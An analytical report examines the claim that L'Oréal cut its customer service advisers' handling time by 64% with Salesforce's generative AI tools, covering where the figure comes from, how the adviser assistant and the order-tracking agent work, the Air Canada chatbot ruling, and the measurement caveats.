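# L'Oréal's 64% cut in customer service handling time with AI

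## What was reported, and by whom

L'Oréal is a French cosmetics group, the largest in the world, whose brands include Maybelline, La Roche-Posay, Kiehl's and YSL Beauty. It recently gave its customer service advisers software built on generative AI. On 5 October 2026, PYMNTS, a trade publication covering payments and online commerce, reported in *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* that the tools cut the average time advisers spend on a case by 64%, from about seven minutes to 2.5, across 25 North American brands.

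The software comes from Salesforce, an American company whose products businesses use to store customer records and manage sales and service. Salesforce advertises the same 64% in *See it. Dream it. Build it*, its online list of customer success stories. Most public information about this large effect comes from Salesforce, which sells the software.

### Cases, advisers and agents

L'Oréal calls its customer service department consumer care. Its staff deal with late parcels, returns, discount codes and questions about what each product does. Requests arrive through channels such as email, chat and text message. The software records each one as a case and tracks it until somebody closes it.

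Suppose a customer emails Kiehl's on Monday evening because a face cream she ordered from its website never arrived. On Tuesday morning an adviser (a human customer service worker) reads the email, finds that the courier lost the parcel, sends another one, writes back and closes the case. If this takes the adviser six minutes of work, the handling time is six minutes, although the customer waited overnight for an answer. Even when advisers handle each case faster, customers may still have to wait if the queue is long enough.

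AI could be used here in two ways. An AI assistant might draft the adviser's reply, or place the replacement order on the adviser's instruction, while the adviser stays in charge of the case. An AI agent deals with the customer directly. If she opened a chat window on the website instead of writing an email, the agent might look up her parcel and tell her where it is, with no adviser involved. When an AI agent can't resolve a request, it passes the conversation to an adviser, which is called a handover. An AI assistant can shorten an adviser's handling time, but when an AI agent handles a request from start to finish, there is no adviser's time to measure.

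The word "agent" is confusing here because call centres have long used it for human workers, and L'Oréal still does. L'Oréal's *Agentic Consumer Care*, a page about its work with Salesforce, describes equipping the company's "Consumer Care Agents", who are people, with "Agentic AI".

### The 64% belongs to the advisers

PYMNTS covered two AI tools in one article. The 64% cut in service time was for human advisers working with an AI assistant across 25 brands. The other tool is an AI agent on the YSL Beauty and Kiehl's websites that tells shoppers where their orders are. A quick reader could wrongly attribute the 64% cut to this agent.

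Salesforce separates the tools more clearly, with four entries on L'Oréal in its list. The entry on help for advisers includes the 64% figure and the 25 brands. Another describes the order agent, which checks who the shopper is, gives updates around the clock and hands complicated questions to advisers. A third describes an agent that troubleshoots the AirLight Pro, a hair dryer. Neither of these two entries includes a percentage. The fourth is an overview of the whole project.

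PYMNTS reported that L'Oréal wants its order agent to answer 60% of order status requests without an adviser. That target is unrelated to the 64% figure, which is a reported saving in advisers' working time.

The phrase "25 North American brands" almost certainly means brands that L'Oréal sells in North America, since many of the group's best-known names are French. Salesforce's entry mentions 25 brands but doesn't name them or give a region, so the region comes from PYMNTS. YSL Beauty and Kiehl's may well be among the 25. If so, advisers for those two brands would have an AI assistant, and an AI agent would answer some of their customers first.

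### Where the number comes from

The figure is older than the PYMNTS article. An archived copy of Salesforce's American list from 14 September 2026, three weeks earlier, already has the entry, under the headline "L'Oréal handles consumer support cases 64% faster with Agentforce". (Agentforce is the brand name Salesforce uses for its AI agents and assistants.)

It could be older still. A search index dates the American list to 30 July and Salesforce's European list, which has the same entry, to 4 August. Those dates are weak evidence because Salesforce keeps adding stories to both lists, so an entry may not be as old as its page. The archived copy of the European list is from 23 October, after PYMNTS had published. The mid-September date is solid, and midsummer is a reasonable guess. Neither date shows when anyone timed the advisers, and Salesforce's entry gives no measurement period.

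L'Oréal's page on Agentic Consumer Care gives no figures. Neither does the shorter description in its *AI Services*, where the company says it wants to free its staff from routine tasks and engage more deeply with more consumers. The public therefore knows the 64% figure through the vendor and the trade press, not through any statement by L'Oréal.

The figure may still be correct. Software vendors normally clear a customer story with the customer before publishing it, so L'Oréal presumably at least didn't object to the number. But a company risks little by letting a supplier advertise a number. If L'Oréal published the figure under its own name, investors and reporters could ask how it had measured it. PYMNTS adds less independent support than a second source usually would, because its headline figure and count of brands match what Salesforce already had online. Both accounts probably rely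 on the same measurement.

Salesforce also has good reason to publicise figures like this one. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* put Agentforce at around $1.2 billion a year and rising, but described customers who were unsure whether their data or organisations were ready for AI agents. Success stories are an obvious way to answer those doubts. The American list has 366 of them, and a company whose handling time had barely changed would be unlikely to be included. So even if the 64% figure is accurate for L'Oréal, it is a poor guide to what other buyers should expect.

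Salesforce's customer stories also don't always make clear whether a number is a forecast or a result. Near the top of the European list, Salesforce writes that Agentforce "will help Formula 1 speed up service response by 80%". Further down the same page, it says Formula 1 "resolves fans' race-day issues 80% faster". The forecast may have come true without anyone updating the older panel, but a reader can't tell. The L'Oréal figure doesn't have this problem, since Salesforce and PYMNTS both present it as a result.

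### The software L'Oréal already had

L'Oréal's advisers had some automation before they used generative AI, so the baseline for the 64% cut could be either that earlier automation or no automation at all.

Salesforce's software had been in L'Oréal's service centres for about seven years by then. In November 2019, Netimperative's *L’Oreal hires Salesforce in global digital push* (2019) described a deal that covered more than 150 online shops in 63 markets, including those of Kiehl's and Yves Saint Laurent Beauté, and customer service centres in more than ten countries. L'Oréal's online revenue had grown by 48.5% in the first half of that year. More online orders bring more questions about them, which is largely why a cosmetics company needs a customer service system.

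An earlier customer story, which Salesforce had online by April 2024, describes what that system became. L'Oréal's information about each customer was spread across several places. Service Cloud, Salesforce's program for service departments, brought it together on one dashboard, where an adviser could see past purchases, past complaints and the current state of an order. It could also open cases automatically. In Salesforce's example, a customer orders a YSL device that mixes lipstick shades, but a supply problem blocks the order. Service Cloud opens a case and sends it to an adviser, who can arrange a new shipment before the customer notices the problem.

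The North American operation also used an older kind of AI. Chatbots handled basic requests, so fewer reached an adviser, and gave advisers options for personalising their messages. The software also sorted incoming email cases by type. Salesforce credits these changes with a 70% rise in staff satisfaction scores.

That figure is hard to use because Salesforce gives no starting score, scale or number of staff. A 70% rise could mean that a team went from 2 to 3.4 on a five-point scale or from 50 to 85 out of 100, which are quite different results. The figure also describes how advisers felt, not whether customers got better answers. In the same story Asmita Dubey, L'Oréal's chief digital and marketing officer, said that Salesforce's Service Cloud shortened case processing because staff no longer had to struggle with so many systems. She made this claim, without a number, at least two years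 before the 64% figure appeared.

The published accounts don't make clear whether the 64% cut in the 2026 report is measured from before or after L'Oréal introduced its earlier system. PYMNTS opens with an adviser who once had to click through about 15 screens to issue a discount code, which is hard to reconcile with a single dashboard. Maybe the dashboard never covered chores like discount codes, which is plausible, since a system can show everything about a customer in one place and still make tasks tedious. Or "once" may refer to a time before the dashboard. If the seven-minute average is that old too, the 64% includes gains from the earlier system and overstates the effect of the newer AI. If the average dates from just before the new tools arrived, advisers who already had chatbots and automatic sorting still cut their handling time by more than half, which would be more impressive.

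Salesforce's product names make the distinction even less clear. In the American list, Salesforce credits the 64% to "Agentforce Service" and Data 360, its product for pooling customer data. The European list has "Service Cloud" in place of "Agentforce Service". Agentforce Service is the new name for Service Cloud, the product L'Oréal was using in the earlier story.

Salesforce was not the only supplier. Retail Technology's *L'Oreal lays down Lore* (February 2024) described Lore, a digital assistant for L'Oréal's customer service that ran on a platform from the Japanese firm NTT DATA and used OpenAI's technology. A promotional page, CIO's *Improving CX with AI: The L'Oréal Story*, says L'Oréal's care teams use software from another vendor, Sprinklr, to automate simple queries and answer customers on WhatsApp. It is unclear whether either product served the North American advisers behind the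 64% figure. The two products do show that L'Oréal was trying several tools for the same purpose, and a vendor's account of its own product is unlikely to say much about the others.

L'Oréal's page on the current project, Agentic Consumer Care, was online by December 2025. It describes a demonstration booth at an event that L'Oréal neither names nor dates. Visitors could use a touchscreen to play a consumer with a problem or the member of staff answering, with Salesforce's AI helping. L'Oréal said it was "augmenting the human interaction, not replacing it". That is a fair description of a tool that drafts an adviser's replies, but it fits less well with the order agent that followed on the YSL Beauty and Kiehl's sites. That agent is meant to resolve requests without a human, although it passes on the hard ones.

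In 2026 Luc Antoine, L'Oréal's global director of innovation for customer experience, appeared with two Salesforce employees at Agentforce World Tour Paris, a Salesforce event. The notice for their session, Salesforce's *L'Oréal*, contains no figures, but it describes the AI as meant to generate new sources of revenue as well as simplify advisers' work. The 64% headline leaves out the revenue aim, which may conflict with short handling times, since an adviser who recommends a second product or talks a customer through a skincare routine will usually take longer over the case.

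## How the two tools work

Neither L'Oréal nor Salesforce has published a full description of the two tools. Salesforce's *Agentforce customer stories* lists two functions for the advisers' AI assistant, drafting replies and validating intent (checking what the customer wants). PYMNTS provides the discount code example and most of the public information about the order agent. Salesforce's product documentation and its stories about other customers help fill in the missing steps, but L'Oréal may have set up its tools differently.

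Companies don't always run everything Salesforce demonstrates. Sasha Semjonova, a reporter at the trade site Salesforce Ben, looked at whether the agents shown at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, worked. Gemma, an agent from the jewellery maker Pandora, was supposed to be a personal shopper, but British customers got something closer to an advanced FAQ bot. PepsiCo's agent wasn't open to the public.

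### What each Salesforce product does

Advisers work in Service Cloud, which stores their cases and can also store help articles, such as a returns policy.

Data 360 brings in information from other systems. A shopper's order may be stored in the online shop's system, her newsletter subscription in the marketing system and last month's complaint in Service Cloud. Data 360 connects these kinds of data with real-time customer profiles, according to the technology news site Techzine.

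Data 360 also helps software search long documents. OpenTable, a restaurant booking company, keeps about 1,500 help articles in Service Cloud, according to Salesforce's *OpenTable dishes out faster restaurant and diner help with Agentforce* (2025). When a diner asks a question, Data 360 finds the relevant passage and supplies it to a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which writes the answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented answers less likely because the model can draw on the passage, but it doesn't rule them out.

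Agentforce provides the language model and a set of actions. An action is an ordinary piece of software that does one job, such as looking up an order or creating a discount. The model chooses which action to run, and with what details, based on what someone types. The action then carries out the task. Both of L'Oréal's tools use Agentforce, so they probably share much of their underlying technology.

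### A case with the AI assistant

Suppose a customer emails Kiehl's: "The pump on my serum is stuck again, and I'm travelling on Friday." Service Cloud opens a case.

Next, the software has to identify the customer's intent, which is hard here because the email contains no request. She might want a replacement, a refund or instructions for unsticking the pump. Fixed rules that search for words like "refund" would find nothing. A language model can usually make a sensible guess, in this case that she wants a working bottle before Friday.

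Salesforce doesn't explain what "validate intent" means in practice. The software might check its initial classification against the customer's records, or it might have the adviser confirm it. Either check would be worthwhile, because every later step depends on getting the intent right. If the software wrongly classifies the email as a request for instructions, it will fetch the wrong article and draft a useless reply. The adviser then loses time on the draft and has to start again.

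The software can fetch the records without a language model. It can use the customer's email address to look up the order, its date and her earlier complaint about the pump. It can compare two dates to check whether the serum is still within the return period, and search the help articles for the brand's policy on faulty products.

The language model then drafts a reply from the email, the records and the policy. The draft might include an apology for the second faulty pump and an offer of an express replacement. L'Oréal could also give the model instructions about each brand's tone, which would help an adviser who covers several of the 25 brands, but no public account confirms that L'Oréal does this.

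Finally, the adviser reads the draft, corrects it and sends it. In this case the adviser might notice that even an express parcel won't arrive by Friday and offer a refund instead. L'Oréal hasn't published how often its advisers rewrite their drafts.

Advisers have good reason to check the drafts. Salesforce's *Bouygues Telecom delivers answers in seconds with agentic service* describes a similar tool that 6,000 contact centre staff use every day at a French telecoms company. Salesforce reports that 95% of the tool's answers are accurate. At that rate, someone who passed on 60 answers a day without checking would give customers about three wrong ones. But an adviser who glances at each draft and presses send will work faster than one who compares it with the order.

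### Fifteen screens for a discount code

Advisers used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to give a customer a discount code, PYMNTS reported. Now they type a prompt and have the code in about one minute. This 90% saving is well above the 64% average, which isn't surprising for an example that opens an article. The old procedure took longer than the average seven-minute case, so discount codes were probably among the advisers' slower jobs.

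PYMNTS doesn't describe the 15 screens. The adviser spent an average of 40 seconds on each, probably finding the customer's record, choosing the brand, setting the discount and its expiry date, and copying details from one screen to the next. The same request fits in one sentence, such as "15% off her next Kiehl's order, valid for 30 days". The language model turns that sentence into the entries a form would need, and an action creates the discount code.

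Salesforce documents a similar ready-made action, in which a user types a request, such as a 10% discount on all transactions above $100, and the software sets up the promotion. That action creates offers for groups of shoppers, but L'Oréal's adviser needs a code for one customer, so L'Oréal probably uses a different action or a modified one.

Only the step that turns a sentence into form entries needs a language model. Fixed rules can do the rest, and they are safer for some of it. For instance, a cap on discounts would stop an adviser who mistyped 15 as 50 from selling a perfume at half price. It isn't known whether L'Oréal has such a cap.

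Issuing a discount code involves hardly any writing, so advisers must previously have spent nearly all of the nine minutes saved finding the right screens and moving information between them. L'Oréal could probably have saved most of that time without generative AI by adding a short form to the advisers' dashboard. But a prompt lets one text box handle dozens of tasks without a separate form for each.

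Drafted replies save writing time, which a better dashboard would barely reduce. Suppose a customer asks whether she can use two products together, and a good reply runs to 120 words. An adviser who types 40 words a minute needs three minutes to write it. Reading a finished draft takes about half a minute, plus any time spent checking it.

Neither PYMNTS nor Salesforce says how much of the average 64% cut came from easier navigation and how much from faster writing. The split matters a lot to other companies, since one whose advisers already work from a single well-designed screen would save time mainly on writing. Navigation may account for a large part of the gain. CX Today's *Salesforce Launches Agentforce Service* describes a redesigned workspace that puts case history and other customer data in one place, and Salesforce says it helped some teams cut case resolution times by 32%. But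 the workspace also suggests next steps to staff, so better navigation may not explain the whole cut. Resolution time also often includes the customer's wait, so the 32% isn't directly comparable with L'Oréal's figure.

### An order question on the website

The AI agent on the YSL Beauty and Kiehl's websites has a narrower job. According to PYMNTS, when a shopper asks where her order is, the agent verifies her identity, pulls live tracking data and answers without a human, using only preapproved language.

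Identity verification has to come early because an order reveals what someone bought and where they live. L'Oréal's method isn't public, but many shops ask for an order number and the matching email address, or send a code to the customer's phone. A program with fixed rules should do this check instead of a language model, because a persistent person can sometimes talk a language model into making an exception.

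In August 2025, OpenTable's agents answered questions from anyone, with no login. They could explain how the company's reward points worked, but because they didn't verify who was asking, they couldn't tell a diner how many points she had. OpenTable planned to add a login later.

Once L'Oréal's agent has verified the shopper, it can find her order and request the parcel's status from the carrier's system, which typically returns a short code with a time and a place. "Live" presumably means that the agent makes this request when the shopper asks, instead of using a copy stored hours earlier. A rule can then match the status to an approved sentence. Salesforce's *Grupo Falabella offers fast, convenient order support with Agentforce* describes a similar exchange in which a customer of the Latin American retailer asks about an order and Agentforce confirms it will arrive the next day.

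The conversation closes if the agent's answer is enough; otherwise, the agent hands it over to an adviser. L'Oréal's handover procedure isn't public, but Salesforce describes OpenTable's. During business hours, OpenTable's agent transfers the diner to a member of staff, passes on the full transcript and opens a case in Service Cloud. At night, it takes the diner's name and email address and opens a case for the next day, so a diner who needs a person may still wait hours.

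A language model has a fairly small part in all this:

| Step | What the step needs | What is public about L'Oréal |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise an order question | A language model, unless the shopper picks the question from a menu | The agent deals with order status requests |
| Verify the shopper | Fixed rules | The agent does this, by an undisclosed method |
| Fetch the tracking data | Fixed rules | The data is live |
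| Choose the answer | Fixed rules for a plain status question, a language model for anything unusual | The wording is preapproved |
| Close or hand over | Fixed rules for a failed identity check, a language model to notice an unhappy customer | Complex questions go to advisers |

CX Today's *Salesforce’s Zahra Bahrololoumi CBE Unveils How Global Brands Are Building Agentic Enterprises* describes Agent Script, a Salesforce scripting language in which staff can write limits for an agent in ordinary words. During a demonstration, Pandora's agent, Gemma, at first failed to offer a customer an appointment. The team changed the agent's logic on the spot and updated it on every channel at once, though a bad change would presumably spread just as fast.

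Companies can also buy agents that are already partly built. Salesforce launched one for customer service in June 2026 (Dotson, 2026, *Salesforce launches Help Agent to simplify AI customer service deployment*). In September it presented a larger set at Dreamforce, including a help agent called Casey and a shopper agent called Carter. A Salesforce manager said that companies could connect such an agent to their existing customer data instead of building one from scratch (Tredger, 2026, *Salesforce deploys new AI agents amid rising AI adoption*). Nothing public links L'Oréal's order agent to these products.

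### Preapproved language and the Air Canada case

PYMNTS doesn't explain how preapproved language works at L'Oréal. In the strictest version, staff write every sentence in advance and the software only fills in the blanks, such as the carrier and the day in "Your order is with FedEx and should arrive on Thursday". A language model can help interpret the question but never writes the answer. A looser version would let the model choose and combine approved passages.

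This stops the agent from making things up. It can't promise a refund that L'Oréal doesn't offer, guess at a delivery date or tell a shopper that a cream will cure her eczema. (In the United States, a claim like that can lead regulators to treat a cosmetic as a drug.)

A chatbot's false statement can cost a company money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small claims body in British Columbia, Canada, held Air Canada liable for a false statement by the chatbot on its website. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The airline's actual policy, on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, ruled out claims after the trip.

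Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, applied for the reduced fare within a week and didn't get it. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

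Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called the decision an incremental development of the law, which had previously dealt with preprogrammed tools. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, pointed out that the decision didn't come from a court, and American courts don't have to follow it. Still, the reasoning is so simple that a company would be unwise to count on a different result elsewhere.

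Air Canada's wrong answer may have been preapproved, so the case may not be a good argument for preapproved language. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, but Moffatt used it on 11 November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, when most company chatbots picked from stored answers. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. That sounds like correcting a script, and if so, a person had written or approved the false sentence. L'Oréal faces the same risk whenever a delivery or refund policy changes and nobody updates the approved text.

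Preapproved language also makes an agent less flexible. OpenTable's old chatbot followed a rigid script. If a diner asked why her account had a reservation she hadn't made and how to dispute the no-show charge, the chatbot might answer only half of the question or reply that it couldn't help. L'Oréal's agent uses a language model to interpret questions, so it should understand shoppers better, but it still has to hand the conversation to an adviser if no approved sentence fits. This restriction would severely limit an agent that gave skincare advice, but it is reasonable for order questions, which have only a few possible answers. L'Oréal aims to automate 60% of those questions, which leaves room for many handovers.

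An approved sentence can still be the wrong reply. If a shopper writes "Can you stop my order? I moved last week" and the software treats this as a status question, it may tell her that her parcel is on its way when she needs to stop it from going to her old address. Tracking data is only as recent as the carrier's last scan, so a parcel in a broken-down van can be listed as "out for delivery" all day. A shopper with two open orders may also get accurate news about the wrong one.

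### A parcel marked "delivered" that never came

Suppose the carrier's system lists a parcel as delivered, but the shopper says it never arrived. The driver may have scanned it too early or left it at the wrong door, or somebody may have stolen it. The shopper may also have the parcel and want another one for free.

She goes to the Kiehl's website and types, "Where is my order? It's not here." The agent verifies her identity, fetches the status and replies with an approved sentence, "Your order was delivered on Tuesday at 2.10 pm." Every part of the system has worked as designed, but the reply doesn't help her. She may well have written because she had already seen the same message from the carrier.

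A better design would treat "delivered" differently from every other status. After giving the delivery time, the agent could ask "Do you have your parcel?" and show yes and no buttons. A fixed rule would send every "no" to an adviser. The question is easy to approve in advance, and the system wouldn't need a language model to classify a message like "your tracking is lying" as a complaint about a missing parcel. L'Oréal hasn't disclosed how its agent handles disputed deliveries.

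After the handover, the AI assistant can collect the address, the price of the order, any earlier claims for missing parcels and the carrier's photo of the doorstep, if L'Oréal's systems hold them. It can also draft a reply. This saves the adviser time on looking things up and writing, but not much on deciding whether to wait another day, ask the carrier to investigate, send a replacement or refund the money. L'Oréal could settle low-value cases with a fixed rule, such as replacing any customer's first missing order under $40, although some customers would take advantage once they found out. The adviser still has to use judgement when a customer who has already reported three missing parcels says a $150 perfume hasn't arrived.

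A handover doesn't necessarily add new evidence either. If the assistant uses the same tracking data as the agent, its draft may begin by telling the customer again that her parcel has arrived, and an adviser in a hurry might send it.

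## What the 64% figure measures and leaves out

The 64% figure comes from a case report, one company's account of what happened when it used AI in customer service. Like a medical case report about a patient who took a drug and got better, it can be accurate without showing how much of the improvement the treatment caused. The figure is also a single average, so it depends heavily on which customer service cases were included and what else changed over the same period.

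### The arithmetic

L'Oréal's advisers used to spend about seven minutes on a case and now spend about 2.5, a saving of 4.5 minutes. As a share of the original time, that is

(7 − 2.5) / 7 = 0.64, or 64%.

Salesforce says in its headline that L'Oréal handles cases "64% faster", but in the summary underneath it says L'Oréal cut handling time by 64%. Someone who works 64% faster finishes 1.64 cases in the time one case used to take, which would only bring seven minutes down to 4.3. A 64% cut would bring it down to about 2.5, which fits the times PYMNTS reported, so the headline understates the result.

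Suppose the 25 brands together receive 1,000 cases a day (an invented number). Cutting the handling time from seven minutes to 2.5 would reduce the daily work from 117 hours to 42, a saving of 75 hours, or about ten people's shifts. An adviser who did nothing but handle cases would complete 24 an hour instead of 8.6, or 2.8 times as many.

In practice, 2.8 times as many cases is the upper limit. If an adviser also spends one minute per case on work the software doesn't time, such as choosing the next case from the queue, the total time per case falls from eight minutes to 3.5, and she closes 2.3 times as many. Faster handling also doesn't bring in more cases, so on a quiet day advisers may spend the saved time waiting. And somebody has to staff the chat window at eight in the morning even if only three people write in.

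Attention is another limit. At 24 cases an hour, an adviser has to take on a new customer's problem every two and a half minutes, or 168 in seven hours. Few people could read each draft properly at that pace all day.

The 64% also depends on how the software measures time. Advisers often run several chats at once. If three chats run side by side for nine minutes, the software could record nine minutes for each, or divide the time and record three. Switching from the first rule to the second would cut the average for these chats by two thirds without any change in the work. There is no sign that L'Oréal did this, but readers need to know how handling time is defined to interpret the figure.

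### Easy cases and hard cases

Average handling time also changes when the mix of easy and hard cases changes. Suppose half of the 1,000 daily cases are order questions that take three minutes each, and the other half are harder cases, such as a bad reaction to a cream, that take 11. The average is seven minutes.

Now an AI agent starts answering 60% of the order questions. The advisers still have all 500 hard cases but only 200 order questions, and they work at the same speed as before.

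| | Before the AI agent | After, counting only advisers' cases | After, counting automated cases as zero minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the average | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Advisers' total work | 7,000 minutes | 6,100 minutes | 6,100 minutes |
| Average per case | 7 minutes | 8.7 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

Average handling time rises by 24% under one way of counting and falls by 13% under the other. The advisers' total work falls by 15 hours a day either way, so total hours would be a better measure of the agent than any average.

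Neither the highlights of PYMNTS's article nor Salesforce's entry shows which cases are in L'Oréal's average. Both attribute the saving to advisers, which suggests the average excludes cases an AI agent closed alone. If so, the order agent on the YSL Beauty and Kiehl's websites probably raised those two brands' averages, which would mean the AI assistant saved more time there than the average shows.

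If L'Oréal counts automated cases as zero minutes, the figure overstates the assistant's effect, but probably not by much. Automation alone would produce a 64% cut only if software closed 64% of all cases by itself, assuming those cases were as hard as the rest. An agent that answers order questions for two of 25 brands can't close nearly that many.

The mix of cases can also shift towards easy ones. Before Christmas, for instance, many more people ask where their parcels are. If order questions rose from half of the cases to three quarters, the average in this example would drop from seven minutes to five without any new tool. But even if every case were an order question, the average would be three minutes, still above L'Oréal's 2.5. The times per type of case in this example are invented, and L'Oréal's real ones may differ.

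L'Oréal's starting average may also have been fairly hard to improve on. If L'Oréal measured it after the North American chatbots described in Salesforce's earlier story began handling some basic requests, the average already excluded many of the quickest cases.

### Cases that come back

Advisers can close a case without solving the customer's problem. Suppose they now work so quickly that they miss things, and one customer in five has to write again. If each of those customers takes another 2.5 minutes, the average time per case rises to three minutes. The saving would then be 57% rather than 64%, assuming no customer had to write again under the old system.

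A reopened case may well take longer the second time, because the customer is annoyed and the obvious answer has already failed. If the second round takes seven minutes, the average becomes 3.9 minutes and the saving is 44%.

The comparison depends on whether the reopening rate has changed. If one in five cases also came back under the old system, and each took as long the second time as the first, the average fell from 8.4 minutes to three, which is still a 64% cut.

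Average handling time can easily miss the extra work when customers write back about the same problem. Some service departments reopen the old case, which adds the extra minutes to it, while others open a new one. If 1,000 customers generate 1,200 cases of 2.5 minutes each because of these new cases, the average stays at 2.5 minutes and the reported saving stays at 64%, although the advisers work 50 hours instead of 42. Managers who judge advisers by their handling time also give them a reason to close doubtful cases early.

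Repeat contacts are unlikely to cancel out a saving this large. The average customer would have to come back almost twice, at 2.5 minutes each time, to bring L'Oréal's handling time back to seven minutes, and the company would almost certainly notice that. Customers would notice a much smaller increase in repeat contacts, because a second exchange that takes L'Oréal 2.5 minutes might mean another night's wait for someone who emails in the evening.

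### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The 64% figure compares handling time before and after the change. Neither PYMNTS's highlights nor Salesforce's entry mentions a group that went without the change. A before-and-after comparison can show that handling time fell and by how much. That is enough for some purposes, such as planning next month's shifts, for which a manager only needs to know how long cases take now.

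The 64% figure can't show how much of the fall in handling time came from the AI. Companies usually change several things at once. For example, L'Oréal might have simplified its refund rules in the same months, so that advisers no longer had to ask a supervisor. Newly hired advisers also get faster with practice, and staff may speed up for a while because a big project has made managers pay attention to their times.

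Other software could also have affected the figure. The Sprinklr software that automates simple queries for L'Oréal's care teams also helps them sort conversations by priority, according to CIO. If L'Oréal introduced it in North America between the two measurements, the 64% cut would reflect its effects as well as those of the Salesforce tools. Better sorting would shorten the average handling time, but automating simple queries would lengthen it by leaving advisers with harder cases.

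A comparison group would help a lot here, and L'Oréal could create one by staggering the rollout across its 25 brands, introducing the assistant at 12 in March and at the other 13 in June. Suppose that by May average handling time had fallen from seven minutes to 2.5 at the first 12 brands and from seven to six at the waiting brands. One minute of the fall would then be due to something other than the assistant. The assistant's own effect would be 3.5 minutes, or 58% of the six minutes cases would have taken without it.

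L'Oréal may have the data for this comparison. Companies often introduce new software team by team, because problems are easier to fix at two brands than at 25. If L'Oréal did so, its case records would allow a rough version of the comparison.

### Reasons to take the figure seriously

The result is still informative despite these doubts, because the drop is large enough to remain substantial after several corrections. If one minute of it would have happened anyway and one case in five now comes back for another 2.5 minutes, the fair comparison is six minutes against three, and the assistant still halves handling time. If the tools did very little, something else must account for a drop of several minutes per case, and ordinary month-to-month variation in an average based on many cases is much smaller than that.

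The number of brands also makes chance a less likely explanation for the drop. At a single brand, the average could fall sharply after a product recall or warehouse problem ended, because the difficult cases would stop arriving. It seems unlikely that this happened at all 25 brands at once. But the brands aren't 25 separate tests, because they share software and may share advisers. If the average covers all their cases together, a few large brands could also account for most of it.

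The saving is also plausible because the assistant removes searching and typing that took time. The discount code task, for example, went from ten minutes to one. If discount codes made up a tenth of all cases, this would take 0.9 minutes off the average, a fifth of the total saving of 4.5 minutes. They could account for the full saving only if they made up half of all cases, which seems very unlikely. So advisers must have become much faster at a range of other tasks, but nobody has published times for those.

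Handling time at these brands probably fell by a lot, and the new tools probably caused most of the fall. The exact size of the effect is much less certain. It could plausibly be 50%, but 10% would be surprising.

### What a reader would need to check it

The table lists the information that would answer most of these questions, and what Salesforce's list entry, Salesforce's earlier story and L'Oréal's pages contain on each point. PYMNTS's highlights add the average times and the region.

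| Information | Why it matters | What L'Oréal and Salesforce offer |
|---|---|---|
| Dates compared | Christmas brings different questions from March | Nothing |
| Number of cases and advisers | An average of 200 cases can be a fluke, an average of 200,000 hardly can | The number of brands, 25 |
| Channels | Advisers can run several chats at once but only one phone call | The earlier story names text messages, chat and email, but has no link to the 64% |
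| Comparison group | It separates the effect of the AI from everything else that changed | Nothing |
| Reopened cases | A closed case may not be a solved one | Nothing |
| Customer satisfaction | A quick reply can be a bad one | An aim to increase it, with no score |
| Staffing | Saved hours can mean fewer jobs, shorter queues or longer conversations | A statement that the AI doesn't replace human interaction |
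| Cost | The software may cost more than the time it saves | Nothing specific to customer service |

L'Oréal almost certainly has most of this data. Case-tracking software normally records when each case arrived, through which channel and whether anyone reopened it, so an analyst could probably produce half of the table in an afternoon. The most useful data for an outsider would be the comparison group, which would help show whether the AI caused the time savings, and the reopened cases, which would help show whether the savings were real.

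L'Oréal's average handling time of two and a half minutes suggests that it measured mainly written cases, because few people can explain a problem and hear the answer by phone that quickly. If so, a company whose customers mostly phone has little reason to expect a similar cut. And if L'Oréal's customers moved from phone to chat between the two measurements, some of the fall is due to that move rather than to AI.

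L'Oréal describes its project as a way to save time and make consumers happier, but so far there is a figure only for the time saved. Handling time could easily fall without making consumers happier, for instance if advisers sent polished drafts that didn't quite answer the question.

The 64% figure does not measure how a company uses the time it saves. In his slides, du Retail (2026), L'Oréal's general manager for AI and data, describes AI as "enhancing our teams to support growth". That would mean using the 75 hours saved in the example to handle more customers with the same staff. A company could also use those hours to employ about ten fewer advisers on any given day.

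Assume that an adviser costs L'Oréal €30 an hour, again an invented number. Saving 4.5 minutes is then worth €2.25 per case. L'Oréal has to use that money to pay for the software, for connecting it to order and customer records, and for the people who keep help articles and approved wording up to date, whose hours aren't counted in handling time. If all this came to €1 per case, L'Oréal would save €1.25 per case, but at €3 it would lose €0.75, even with the 64% cut in handling time.

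### The 60% is a target

L'Oréal aims to automate 60% of order status requests, but this target doesn't show what share of them the agent on the YSL Beauty and Kiehl's websites closes today.

Reaching 60% would also save less work than it might seem. In the example above, where order questions are half of all cases, an agent that answers 60% of them handles 30% of all cases. But these cases are shorter, so the advisers' work falls by only 13%. If half of the order questions arrive by email and the agent only works on the website, it would handle 15% of all cases and about 6% of the work by answering 60% of the website order questions. The target is also modest because "where is my parcel?" is only one kind of order question. Changing an address or cancelling an order is harder to automate, since the agent has to change something instead of looking it up.

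L'Oréal's own statements about customer service are mostly aims too. The company writes on its AI services page that the Salesforce project "will transform" consumer care. *L'Oréal unveils the future of beauty at its VivaTech 2026 Beauty Odyssey* (2026), released in June ahead of the VivaTech technology fair in Paris, lists "AI Care Agents" and a beauty assistant on WhatsApp among the services that draw on the company's store of beauty knowledge, but gives no results for the agents.

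If advisers spent two of the 4.5 minutes saved on the deeper engagement L'Oréal says it wants, average handling time would rise to 4.5 minutes and the reported saving would fall to 36%, though L'Oréal might consider that a better outcome.

### The investor days and the technology budget

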